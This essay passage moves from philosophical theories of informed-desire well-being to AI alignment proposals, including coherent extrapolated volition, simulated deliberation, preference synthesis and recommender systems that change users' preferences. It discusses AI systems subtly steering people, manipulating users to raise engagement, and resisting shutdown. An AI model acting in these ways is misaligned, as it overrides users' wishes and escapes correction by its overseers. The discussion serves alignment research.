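The adviser was supposed to know what every option would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, and his later paper illustrates the difficulty with first kisses. To compare all the first kisses she might have, a woman would need to know what each is like for someone who has never kissed anyone. After the first few, she could no longer find out. A better memory would not help, because the inexperience is part of what she is trying to learn about. The same problem arises with a religious life in which the believer never hears a serious argument against her faith, because someone who knows all the arguments cannot know first-hand what it is like to have heard none.

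Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that different lives would make the same person into different people. A girl of eighteen, for example, could become a soldier or a cellist. As a soldier, she would come to care about courage and loyalty in ways the cellist would find hard to appreciate, and she might find the cellist's concern with musical phrasing just as odd. Rosati cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who defends the view that comparing one person's possible lives raises the same problem as comparing two people's welfare.

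A defender of this view could have the adviser live each life in turn, rate it out of ten, and forget it before starting the next. But the adviser would rate one life as a soldier and another as a cellist, and nothing shows that a seven would mean the same thing in both cases.

A less demanding version of the theory seems more promising. The woman can choose between two kinds of evening without comparing every life open to her, and she has had plenty of both. An informed preference can then guide an ordinary choice even if nobody could be informed about everything. But the theory no longer defines what is good for her over a whole life, which was its original purpose. In 2009 Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible available, but he said he was not answering this objection, which he also finds in papers by Velleman and Loeb.

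### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

Small improvements in knowledge cause little trouble. Loeb observes that when someone learns more and her desire changes, the new desire seems better than the old one, and the information seems to be the reason. Lonnie would probably lose interest in the milk if someone told him what it would do to him. Railton relies on reactions like this. If a person wonders whether something is good for her and finds that her informed self would not want her to want it, her doubt will normally grow, though she may still want it.

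The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks what a self with full information would be like. No human brain could hold it all, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain as large as a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines that compute something no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. He tells Carlsmith that creating a world of puppies playing in the grass instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he had gone through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he does not think this settles whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien with a human past.

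Rosati questions the authority of even a person's own informed self. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) reports Rosati's argument that full-information theories identify people with their present motives and so cannot properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. A timid man's informed self, for example, might advise him to avoid every quarrel, though he wishes he were brave. Beaulieu replies that this wish is one of his motives too. An adviser who takes account of all his motives will consider his ideals and may tell him to practise standing up to people.

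This answers the charge that the theory leaves ideals out, but it leaves open how much they should count. Carlsmith gives the example of a woman who wants her colleague to fail and also wishes she did not want this. Both are desires, so if a person's desires are all we have to go on, we need a reason to let a desire about desires outrank the rest, even though doing so is natural. The woman who says she would rather read may have an ideal of herself as a reader, but an adviser who counted that ideal among her motives would still not know whether it should outweigh her wish to rest.

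### The order in which a person learns

Two advisers could start from the same person, end up with the same information and still want different things. Railton mentions this possibility. He suggests reaching A+ by a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire, but says this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the result, which he calls a big "if".

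A simple model shows how the order of a person's experiences could matter. Let w be how much a man cares about helping strangers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose he gives money away whenever w is above 0.5. His w starts at 0.5. Living among people in need moves w halfway from its current value to 1, and reading a brilliant novel in praise of selfishness halves it.

| Order | After the first experience | After the second |
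|---|---|---|
| People in need, then the novel | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| The novel, then people in need | 0.25 | 0.625 |

He gives money away in the second case and not in the first, though he has learned the same things. Going over each lesson repeatedly, as Brandt's patient does, would not help. If he keeps alternating between the two, w eventually moves back and forth between close to 1/3 after each rereading of the novel and close to 2/3 after each reminder of the people in need, so his informed preference would depend on which he had thought about last.

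Railton has a second argument, which does not depend on the order. People who differ sharply in their desires, for example about careers, usually also differ in their beliefs, and people whose beliefs become more alike tend to become more alike in what they want. If desires follow beliefs this closely, everything A+ believes might together determine nearly everything he wants. But the pattern could also arise because desires shape beliefs. Someone who wants to be a surgeon reads about surgery, so her beliefs may differ from a farmer's because her desires already did. Railton presents the argument only as a possible start to an answer, which seems right.

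Some disagreement between advisers would be harmless. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case A has several equally good options. The case in the table is harder because each adviser is confident and thinks the other is wrong.

### Why actual wants should need improving

Sobel's theory is subjectivist: a person's desires make things good for her, so there is no separate fact about her good that they could get right or wrong. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who believes this should look past her actual desires. He compares the idealised self to a watch. We clean a watch and change its battery because we want it to show the correct time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would also be right. Similarly, it makes sense to consult a person's informed desires if they detect what is good for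 her better than her actual desires do, but a subjectivist says that they create it.

Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that informed desires give more believable answers, but he argues that choosing them for that reason is ad hoc, because the subjectivist has adjusted the theory only after seeing that actual desires give the wrong results. People ordinarily trust their desires more when they know more, and Enoch thinks this habit reflects a belief, perhaps a false one, that there are independent truths about value to discover. He allows that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position.

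Mill could avoid the objection if his judges only report which pleasure is better, since experience would then make their reports more reliable. Railton's comparison with radioactive decay gives him a similar defence, because his adviser responds to facts about A that already exist. But Railton would still have to explain why those facts, among all the facts about A, make up A's good, and it is hard to see how he could do so without mentioning what A+ would want.

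Sobel answers Enoch on behalf of subjectivists. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are badly matched and the marriage would be miserable. Sobel says that her desire is, in a sense, for the marriage she wrongly imagines rather than the one she would actually have. For him, information matters because it makes her desire a response to the option as it really is. He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The tester has the person rinse their mouth between samples and varies the order, and can do this without any idea of which flavour the person ought to like best.

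Someone could object that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, so the test only helps her find the means to an end she already had. That would leave open whether information should ever change what she wants for its own sake. Sobel notes that Enoch does not rely on this distinction between means and ends. Enoch holds that the natural starting point for a subjectivist is to count all actual desires, because only these connect a person's good with the person as she is. Sobel replies that this would include desires she wishes she did not have, and that people rarely feel alienated from the wants they would have if they knew more. For example, a visitor who asks a local where to eat does not worry that the answer might give her a new desire.

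This is a good answer, but full-information theories usually assume more than it supports. It explains why the woman should have an accurate idea of what the feed and the novel would be like, but not why she should also be calm, empathetic or free of "bias". Carlsmith asks why an idealiser should prefer a calm state of mind to a heated one, and what it could mean for someone's values to be biased if there is no independent truth about values. Each extra condition adds a judgement about what she ought to be like.

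A subjectivist might do without idealisation. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites Lin (2017, 2019) as denying that a theory of welfare needs it. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, relies on what a person already wants for its own sake. Someone who drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin wanted a pleasant drink, and we don't need an imaginary adviser to see that he didn't get one. Enoch asks Hubin, too, why only some desires should count. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* offers one possible answer. It starts from the idea that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely foreign to her own ends, and it gives priority to the desires she identifies with most strongly.

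Views like Hubin's are less good at explaining goods that create new wants. A man who has never cared about children may come to love his daughter for her own sake, and it would be strained to say she merely satisfies a desire he had before she was born. A subjectivist could look instead at the wants he would have in the life that includes her. That also avoids idealisation, but it favours any life that people learn to be content with. The clerk might score well on this measure because she has stopped hoping for promotion.

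### When the advisers disagree

If different ways of idealising a person give different answers, a theory needs some ground for preferring one of them. Carlsmith considers three possible grounds. One is independent of the person, such as the claim that full information is the best position to judge from. But a person could know every fact and still be torn between two things she values for their own sake.

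We could instead idealise her by the method she now favours. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for having an AI system work out what people would want on reflection, partly takes this approach. Yet she may have no settled view about methods, and any view she has may be mistaken. She might endorse a way of thinking that locks in her present errors. We could try to avoid this by using the method she would favour once idealised, but that is circular because we would first have to know how to idealise her. Carlsmith adds that almost any process can be endorsed by the person it produces. For example, a man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely recommend the brainwashing.

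Carlsmith still thinks informed selves can be useful. He thinks many of them might eventually converge, and that even if they did not, they would probably still agree on much. He expects that few of his possible selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can treat brick-eating as a mistake without deciding which self has the final say. Similarly, any version of the woman who knew the facts would correct her belief that she will watch for only ten minutes, whether or not she then chose the novel.

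Where the advisers still disagree, Carlsmith thinks a person has to decide which of them to listen to, and that in doing so she partly creates her values. He describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self, since what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can choose how to respond to it.

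Carlsmith admits he has not fully worked out a difficulty this leaves. If a person may overrule any adviser, it is unclear what could make her choice of advisers wrong, or how it differs from picking one at random. He suggests that such a choice is in a sense infallible because she is not trying to match anything. Many people will find that hard to believe of the friend who chooses to follow Voldemort, but it is easier to accept for the woman on her sofa. If some of her informed selves would read and others would watch, and she has never decided how much being a reader matters to her, a system that searches for her informed preference will not find one until she decides.

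## Proposals to have AI work out what people would want on reflection

A designer who wants a system to act on people's informed preferences needs a procedure for finding them, and that procedure must handle cases where different informed versions of the same person would want different things. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed one for a future machine far more intelligent than its makers. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

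### Extrapolating what humanity would want

The procedure would start from detailed knowledge of every living person's mind, perhaps including complete brain scans. The machine would work out what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together.

These conditions change more than a person's beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

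Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. They apply to the woman with the video feed as follows.

| Measure | What it captures | How it might arise for her |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the result is | Whether she ends up preferring the feed or the novel depends on what she happens to learn first |
| Muddle | How far the result contradicts itself | She would regret the feed if she watched it and the novel if she read it |
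| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now | After centuries of thought she would want an evening that she cannot now understand |

The machine would then look for coherence, which means strong agreement among many people's volitions without strong opposition. It would weigh how strong and clear people's wishes are rather than take a majority vote, so 10% of people with a strong and clear wish against something might be enough to stop it, even if 60% had a weak and muddled wish for it. Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the world's cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

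When spread and muddle are too great, the machine should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. If humanity's future depends on a decision people have not yet made, it should keep the options open until they make it. So it should not decide for the woman how much being a reader matters to her. Yudkowsky would also prefer it to set a few general rules that people can understand and leave the details of their lives alone.

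The machine first works out what procedure people would want it to follow, so its output may be a new procedure, rather than a list of wishes, and could replace the original procedure entirely. Yudkowsky wrote in the same essay that part of it was already obsolete, because he had confused a way of asking what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He moved his rules about coherence into the description, since requiring broad agreement at the start could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct. This makes it less clear how much agreement the first procedure needs.

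The programmers also choose where the process starts. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He is content with this as long as people end up somewhere good to live. But if the final procedures give different answers about what is good, the choice of starting point would settle the question, and the process would partly create humanity's reflective preferences as well as find them.

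### How anyone would notice a mistake

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted future before the AI acts on the result and answer only yes or no. But even a good future would probably contain something that shocks people today. An American from 1800 shown the year 2000 might have wrongly vetoed it because he was appalled by interracial marriage.

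Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, illustrates the same problem with ancient Greeks who admired glorious death in battle. If they had built such a machine, they might have overruled its answer when they saw that it contained no glorious deaths. But if they had virtuously refused to look, a programming error could have destroyed them. Making the judge more tolerant cannot completely remove this problem, because the judge must still tell a moral discovery from a malfunction, and both may look wrong.

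According to Arbital's account, if people's extrapolated volitions agree on nothing, not even on wanting to survive, the programmers have probably extrapolated them badly and should think again. But the account warns against trying a dozen versions until one passes, because that version would probably still have hidden flaws. People are expected to disagree on smaller matters, such as pizza toppings. The machine should leave those alone, but it could still protect everyone from being killed.

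A note that Yudkowsky added to this account in 2023 describes an error of this hidden kind. He had mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which delegates bargain, each spending most of its influence on what matters most to it. Bargaining needs a fallback in case the delegates fail to agree, and in Bostrom's original version the fallback was to make a randomly chosen delegate dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what would happen if 1% of delegates wanted to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if the other 99% all wanted the same heaven, the fallback would be worth

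0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to them, which is worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1% control of everything in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who could not reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to carry out the proposal.

Yudkowsky no longer recommends using extrapolated volition for the first very capable AI. According to Arbital's account, that AI should do a limited task, and people might agree in advance to use extrapolated volition for a later one. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay last updated in May 2025, he calls the approach unworkable on a first try because what the AI would have to learn is too strange and complicated to teach.

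### A long simulated deliberation

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define a similar goal precisely. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find its goal instead of what the goal is. In Christiano's version, the designer uses data about a real person's brain to define a simulation of that person. The simulated person has enormous computing power and as much time as she needs to think. She eventually produces a utility function, and the real machine's goal is to maximise it.

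Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form of such a goal:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The machine takes whichever action has the highest expected value of U. Running the simulation might need more computing power than exists, but the machine only has to reason about what the result would probably be, much as we can know that the millionth prime number is odd without calculating it. Even a fairly weak machine could predict that almost nobody, after a thousand years of thought, would conclude that the machine should have poisoned the woman. It would have far more trouble predicting what she would conclude about her evenings.

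The designer chooses the person to simulate, her first surroundings and her tools, and the simulated person chooses most of the other conditions. She might make copies of herself to argue with, or alter her own mind to think better. After centuries of this, what she wants may owe more to those choices than to anything she wanted at the start, so it would be strange to say that the simulation had found her preferences. She might also go mad from isolation, or her copies might pressure one another to agree so strongly that none dared to point out a mistake.

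A defender could reply that she would know about such dangers and guard against them, for example by isolating one group of copies and having another watch it for odd behaviour. This is a good reply for dangers she can foresee, but the watchers would start with her blind spots. If all the copies went wrong together, nobody outside would notice, because the real machine acts on a prediction of their conclusion and no human reads their arguments.

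Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. These objections don't refute his claim, because they describe how the deliberation could go wrong without showing that it obviously would.

### Building one ranking from many partial preferences

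Armstrong, whose theorem with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person values, wanted people to settle more of the definition themselves before handing the problem to an AI. In his research agenda, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining what it finds.

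The inputs are partial preferences, which Armstrong locates in a person's mental models of the world. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The AI sorts these into types, including preferences about the world, about what kind of person to be, and about the person's other preferences (meta-preferences). It then combines them into one utility function that represents what she values around that time.

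Suppose the woman's partial preferences have the following strengths. The numbers are invented.

| Partial preference | Favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Being amused straight away | Feed | 6 |
| Resting after work | Feed | 2 |
| Being someone who reads | Novel | 4 |
| Being alert tomorrow | Novel | 2 |

The strengths add up to 8 for the feed and 6 for the novel. But she also has a meta-preference: she wishes that immediate amusement affected her less. If the method responds by halving the strength of her desire for amusement, the feed's total falls to 5 and the novel wins. If it reduces that strength by only a quarter, the feed still wins by 6.5 to 6. The novel wins only when the reduction is more than one third. The table doesn't include the size of the reduction, so whoever designs the method has to choose it.

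Armstrong is open about this in his agenda. He starts with a default method of combining preferences, partly to stop meta-preferences from running out of control, and lets some meta-preferences adjust it. For example, a wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so applying it repeatedly could increase its weight until nothing else the person cares about remained. He also aims for an adequate result instead of an elegant one, since an elegant formula might leave out things people really value. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and suggests that there may be a cleaner way to combine them than the agenda's.

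The method could fail before it combines any preferences, because it depends on knowing which brain states represent which preferences. It also gives the AI a lot of authority over people's plans. If a man wants to date a woman because he thinks it will make him happy and respected, the AI records happiness and respect as what he wants. If it predicts that dating her won't make him happy and respected, it steers him away.

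Armstrong argues that even a rough version could avoid disaster. Suppose a machine considered ending all human contact because contact can be painful. We can easily see that people would not want this, so a more intelligent machine with a reasonable definition of their preferences should see it too. That seems right if the definition is roughly correct, but such a check can only catch failures that are obvious to us.

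Because the woman's preferences conflict, the method has to build a single ranking rather than discover one, and she may not accept it. Armstrong expects people with inconsistent preferences to resist when a machine tells them what they truly want, and he suggests that if the result were safe enough, the AI might subtly steer them towards it. If the woman protests that the ranking isn't hers, that could be the resistance Armstrong expects, but she could also be right, and steering her would remove one of the few ways to notice the error.

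### Reflective dialogue with real participants

None of these procedures has gone further than theory or toy models. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a much smaller procedure with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. Twenty-one of them watched a simulated agent pick apples on a grid of four orchards, only one of which belonged to it, and were asked to teach a system what they meant by respectful behaviour. The other nine said what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid harming someone.

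Each person first commented on a few examples that the system had chosen to be as different as possible. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others they might consider. The person explained why these did or did not matter, and could go back and revise their comments. The system then asked about the case it was least sure of. It measured its uncertainty as

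1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|,

so a case it rated 90% likely to be respectful scored 0.2, and one it rated 55% likely scored 0.9. The conversation took an average of 16 minutes in the apple study and 18 in the car study. The model then used the whole conversation to predict how the person would judge new cases.

Blair and colleagues tested the predictions by having participants judge 50 cases themselves after the conversation. They compared the system with a version that saw people's comments on similarly chosen examples but did not prompt them to reflect, and with small neural networks trained on 30 of the judgements.

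| How the system learned | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Comments without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's judgements | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so a system that always gave the same answer would score 50%. People disagreed a lot about what respect was, which explains why combining their judgements did not help. One participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. People agreed more about the car, where both networks did better than the dialogue, though the networks needed more examples from each person.

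The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study, with a plausible range of 5 to 13. The second study's 12-point gain is much less certain because only nine people took part. A newer model might do better than GPT-3.5, but 68% accuracy is much too low for a system that acts on a person's behalf without asking.

The results also do not show whether the dialogue revealed preferences people already had or created new ones. Several participants changed their idea of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered. Since they judged the test cases afterwards, the system may have predicted their judgements better partly because it had influenced them. Blair and colleagues see this change as an advantage, because they think people form preferences in new situations by reflecting, rather than just looking up ones they already have. That is plausible for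 apple-picking agents, about which few people had a view beforehand, but the designers of the dialogue chose what people reflected on.

An experimenter could learn more by randomly assigning people to two groups that hear different suggestions. If the group that heard about ownership came to define respect by ownership, and the group that heard about tidiness defined it by tidiness, much of each definition would have come from the dialogue. If both groups reached similar definitions and still held them a month later, that would be better evidence that the dialogue had helped people express views of their own.

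### Asking for values instead of preferences

A related method is to interview people about the reasons for their choices. Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot ask people what they would pay attention to when deciding how an AI should respond to a difficult question. The chatbot summarised each answer as a value, and participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgements in a "moral graph", in which an arrow from one value to another means that people considered the second wiser in that context.

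Suppose the question is how an assistant should help a user decide how to spend an evening. One person might value noticing what gives the user relief, and another might value noticing what the user will be glad of next week. If many people think the second value is a wiser version of the first, the assistant follows the second. But these judgements are still stated preferences, and people might favour the value that sounds nobler. The graph shows which reasons people endorse after a short interview, but not whether people who adopted the winning value would have better evenings.

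*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), to which Klingefjord was a main contributor, includes describing values by what a person attends to among its "thick models of value". The paper calls for AI systems, and the companies and governments that use them, to work with descriptions of values that include some account of why people hold them. A bare ranking can show that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant helping a user with a health question learns that he wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

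Like earlier critics of purified and idealised preferences, they argue that nobody can correct preferences without relying on outside judgements. They add that even choosing what to ask requires such judgements, because a system could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons. For example, finding out whether she values integrity requires a judgement that she should be asked about keeping promises under pressure.

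This is a fair criticism of idealised preferences, but it applies to thick models too. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. The woman's hour with the feed could express a taste for videos or the value of looking after herself when she is exhausted, depending on how the interviewer asks about it. However, she can read the description of her value and reject it, which she could not do with a number in a preference model. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

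### Acting on present wishes and allowing correction

A designer could avoid much of this difficulty by having the system do what people want now and change course when they object. Yudkowsky himself recommends something like this between friends. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. If the friend hears the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky does not extend this to very powerful machines, and he would not call it help if a genie warned someone that a wish would kill them and then granted it because they insisted.

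Being able to correct an assistant can matter more than how often it is right at first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assistant that follows the woman's present wishes has a 40% chance of getting her evenings wrong, and she corrects any mistake after a week. The expected loss is 0.4 bad weeks. Another assistant extrapolates what she would want and has only a 20% chance of being wrong, but it ignores her objections because it thinks she is ill-informed. Over a year, its expected loss is 0.2 × 52, or 10.4 bad weeks.

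The first assistant's advantage depends on her noticing that something is wrong. If she misses half of its mistakes, and those last all year, its expected loss becomes

0.4 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 52) = 10.6 weeks,

and the advantage is gone. Since people often miss what their habits cost them, an assistant that follows present wishes should still tell her what it has observed, such as how she slept after each kind of evening.

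An assistant could also extrapolate her wishes and accept correction. It might predict that she will regret the feed, tell her so, and offer the novel. If she understands the warning and opens the feed anyway, it lets her. This seems better than either of the other approaches, but it follows her present wish and uses the extrapolation only as advice. That would be enough for choosing how to spend an evening, because she can decide differently tomorrow. If the choice were irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of her late father's letters, the assistant would have a stronger case for delaying and asking again. Yudkowsky similarly wanted to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

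In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that building a very powerful AI that accepts correction also looks unworkable, though less so than building one that acts on extrapolated volition. A machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. He and his colleagues at MIRI, a research institute, tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. His objection applies to machines capable of resisting correction, so it is not a reason to deny the woman a switch on her phone. But it means that a designer who relies on people's objections to correct a more powerful system must first make sure the system will still respond to those objections.

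## When the system changes the habits it learns from

A person can correct an assistant only if she still objects to what it does. Six months of the feed might leave the woman with no wish to read and no complaints. Her choices, remarks and considered judgement would then all favour the feed. That would be weak evidence that the assistant had served her well, because the assistant had helped to shape all three. Philosophers discussed this problem long before recommender systems existed, in cases where law, poverty or upbringing had shaped what people wanted.

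### Wants that fit the circumstances

Eight years after tying a man's practical interest to his habits, Mill wrote *The Subjection of Women* (1869), about people whose habits someone else had formed. In it he considers the claim that men's rule over women differs from other kinds of domination because women accept it voluntarily.

He answered that many women did not accept it. Thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and he thought others kept quiet because they had learned that such wishes were improper. He also thought silence proved little, because a wife who showed in court that her husband had beaten her went back to living under his power, where he was likely to beat her again for complaining.

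Besides arguing that women's behaviour was poor evidence of what they wanted, Mill argues that men had shaped the wants themselves. He says men wanted a willing slave instead of a forced one, and "turned the whole force of education" to that purpose. Girls learned from their earliest years that a good woman submits and lives for others. A wife depended on her husband for every pleasure and could seek social standing only through him, so girls' upbringing centred on being attractive to men. Mill suggests that if young serfs had grown up competing for their lord's affection in the same way, nearly everyone would now think that serfs and lords were different by nature.

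This complicates what he wrote in 1861. Someone who knew such a wife's habitual feelings and thoughts could predict that she would defer to her husband, but the people who gained from her deference had given her those habits.

The philosopher Jon Elster discusses a less deliberate kind of adaptation, using the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we judge an arrangement only by how well it satisfies people's wants, the fox loses nothing when someone fences off the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify the fence. Elster distinguishes the fox, who doesn't notice his wants changing, from someone who deliberately trains himself to want what he can get, as a Stoic might.

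Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum both described harsher cases, in which people come to accept deprivation. A woman who has always eaten last may say in a survey that she is as content as someone who has enough to eat.

Critics reply that it is disrespectful to discount what such people want. A wife who gives way to her husband may want a quiet house and her children near her, and may know exactly what she would lose by leaving. In that case she has made a sensible choice among bad options and would take a better one if it appeared, so her wants haven't shrunk to fit her situation. Critics can also point out that everyone learns what to want, including a professor who prizes her independence.

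Mill doesn't propose to make the wife's decisions for her, so this reply, though good against anyone who does, doesn't apply to him. He says that matters in which an individual is directly interested "never go right but as they are left to his own discretion", and he asks for the law to stop excluding women from occupations. Nobody needs a law to keep weak-armed men from becoming blacksmiths, because they can earn more elsewhere. Similarly, if women really did not want to be doctors, nobody would need to forbid it. We can therefore deny that a woman's contentment justifies a barrier while still respecting her choices. In the same way, a job-search system could keep showing some notices for senior posts to the clerk who no longer reads them, and leave her free to ignore them.

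### A reward function that the system can change

With a recommender system, the thing that learns a person's wants is also one of the things that shapes them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. The standard model has a single reward function. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. The system's action a can change both the state of the world, s, and the person, with probabilities given by

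T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Suppose an assistant is planning the woman's next ten evenings, and that a single evening with the feed permanently changes what she values.

| | Value of an evening with a book | Value of an evening with the feed |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 3 | 1 |
| After one evening with the feed | 1 | 5 |

Ten evenings with books score 30. The score for ten evenings with the feed depends on which version of her does the judging. If she judges each evening as she is when it begins, the first counts for 1 and the other nine for 5 each:

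1 + 9 × 5 = 46.

Her first self would give the ten evenings 10 × 1 = 10, and her last self would give them 10 × 5 = 50.

The first self wants books every evening and the last self wants the feed, so no plan is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous. More data would not help, because the assistant in this example already has every number.

We also cannot tell from the numbers which self to trust. In the paper's main example, Bob does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want it to if exposure had made him a believer. Most people would side with the original Bob. But the woman's numbers could equally describe a girl who finds the violin dull until she has played it for a while, and most people would side with the girl who has come to love it. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that Bob's numbers fit other stories in which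 the influence seems welcome.

An economist who followed Becker and Murphy might say that the woman's preferences have not changed, because she has always had one reward function, which gives the feed 1 if she has been reading and 5 if she has been watching. But if he then adds up the rewards over ten evenings to give the feed 46, he has adopted day-by-day judging without giving a reason for it. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that including θ in the description of the world does not settle whose evaluation should count.

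### Which self common training methods serve

Designers seldom choose between these selves explicitly, but they can do so implicitly through how they collect feedback and train a system. Carroll and colleagues match common methods to the rules they most resemble.

| Who judges | Books | Feed | Training that roughly follows this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman as she is each evening | 30 | 46 | Reinforcement learning that maximises clicks or other engagement over time |
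| The woman at the end | 30 | 50 | RLHF in which raters judge a finished response |
| The woman at the start | 30 | 10 | Learning a reward function once, then optimising it over a long interaction |
| The woman tonight, ignoring later evenings | 3 | 1 | Recommender systems that maximise immediate engagement |

Each click reflects what the user is like when she clicks, so a system that maximises total clicks counts her clicks fully even after it has changed her. Over n evenings, books score 3n and the feed scores 1 + 5(n − 1), which is higher whenever n is more than 2. An assistant that plans at least three evenings ahead would therefore accept a lower score on the first evening to make the woman easier to please.

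In RLHF, a rater usually judges a response after reading it, when it may already have changed her mind. Judging afterwards favours the feed even over a single evening. Looking back, the woman rates the evening 5 if she watched and only 3 if she read.

Inverse reinforcement learning roughly follows the rule in the third row if people's values don't change while they demonstrate what they want. RLHF could also go in the last row, because a designer can treat either a whole reply or each word fragment as one step. Carroll and colleagues make these matches informally and with several simplifying assumptions, including that a system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes. The matches show what training would reward, but not that any particular chatbot has learned to change its users.

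The short-sighted rule in the last row recommends a book every evening, because 3 is more than 1 and the woman never changes. But if she spent one evening watching videos a friend had sent, the same assistant would offer her the feed from then on.

A system built to be short-sighted may also come to act as if it plans ahead. In 2016, YouTube chose videos partly by predicting how long a user would watch over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove that such a system will eventually make the same recommendations as one that plans ahead, if the company keeps retraining it on its own results and its predictions are accurate enough. The woman's assistant might likewise learn from other users that people who got the feed on the first evening gave higher scores over the next ten. Carroll and colleagues caution that real recommender systems are messier than the one in their proof.

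### The cost of each rule

Day-by-day judging assumes that a 5 from the later woman means more than a 3 from the earlier one, but nothing in her choices shows this. If we halve both of the later woman's numbers, to 0.5 and 2.5, she still prefers the feed five to one. But ten evenings with the feed now score 1 + 9 × 2.5 = 23.5, so books score higher. Carroll and colleagues also describe a person who, both before and after the system influences him, would rather it left him alone. He gives higher numbers to everything afterwards, so under this rule the system should influence him anyway.

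Judging by the last self ignores every earlier objection. Any change counts as a success if it leaves the person pleased enough.

Judging by the first self protects the woman's reading, but only because she started out as a reader. If she had installed the assistant after a month of watching, it would have kept her on the feed even if she later began to miss books. This rule can also lead a system to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his first self would push him into poetry and keep him there.

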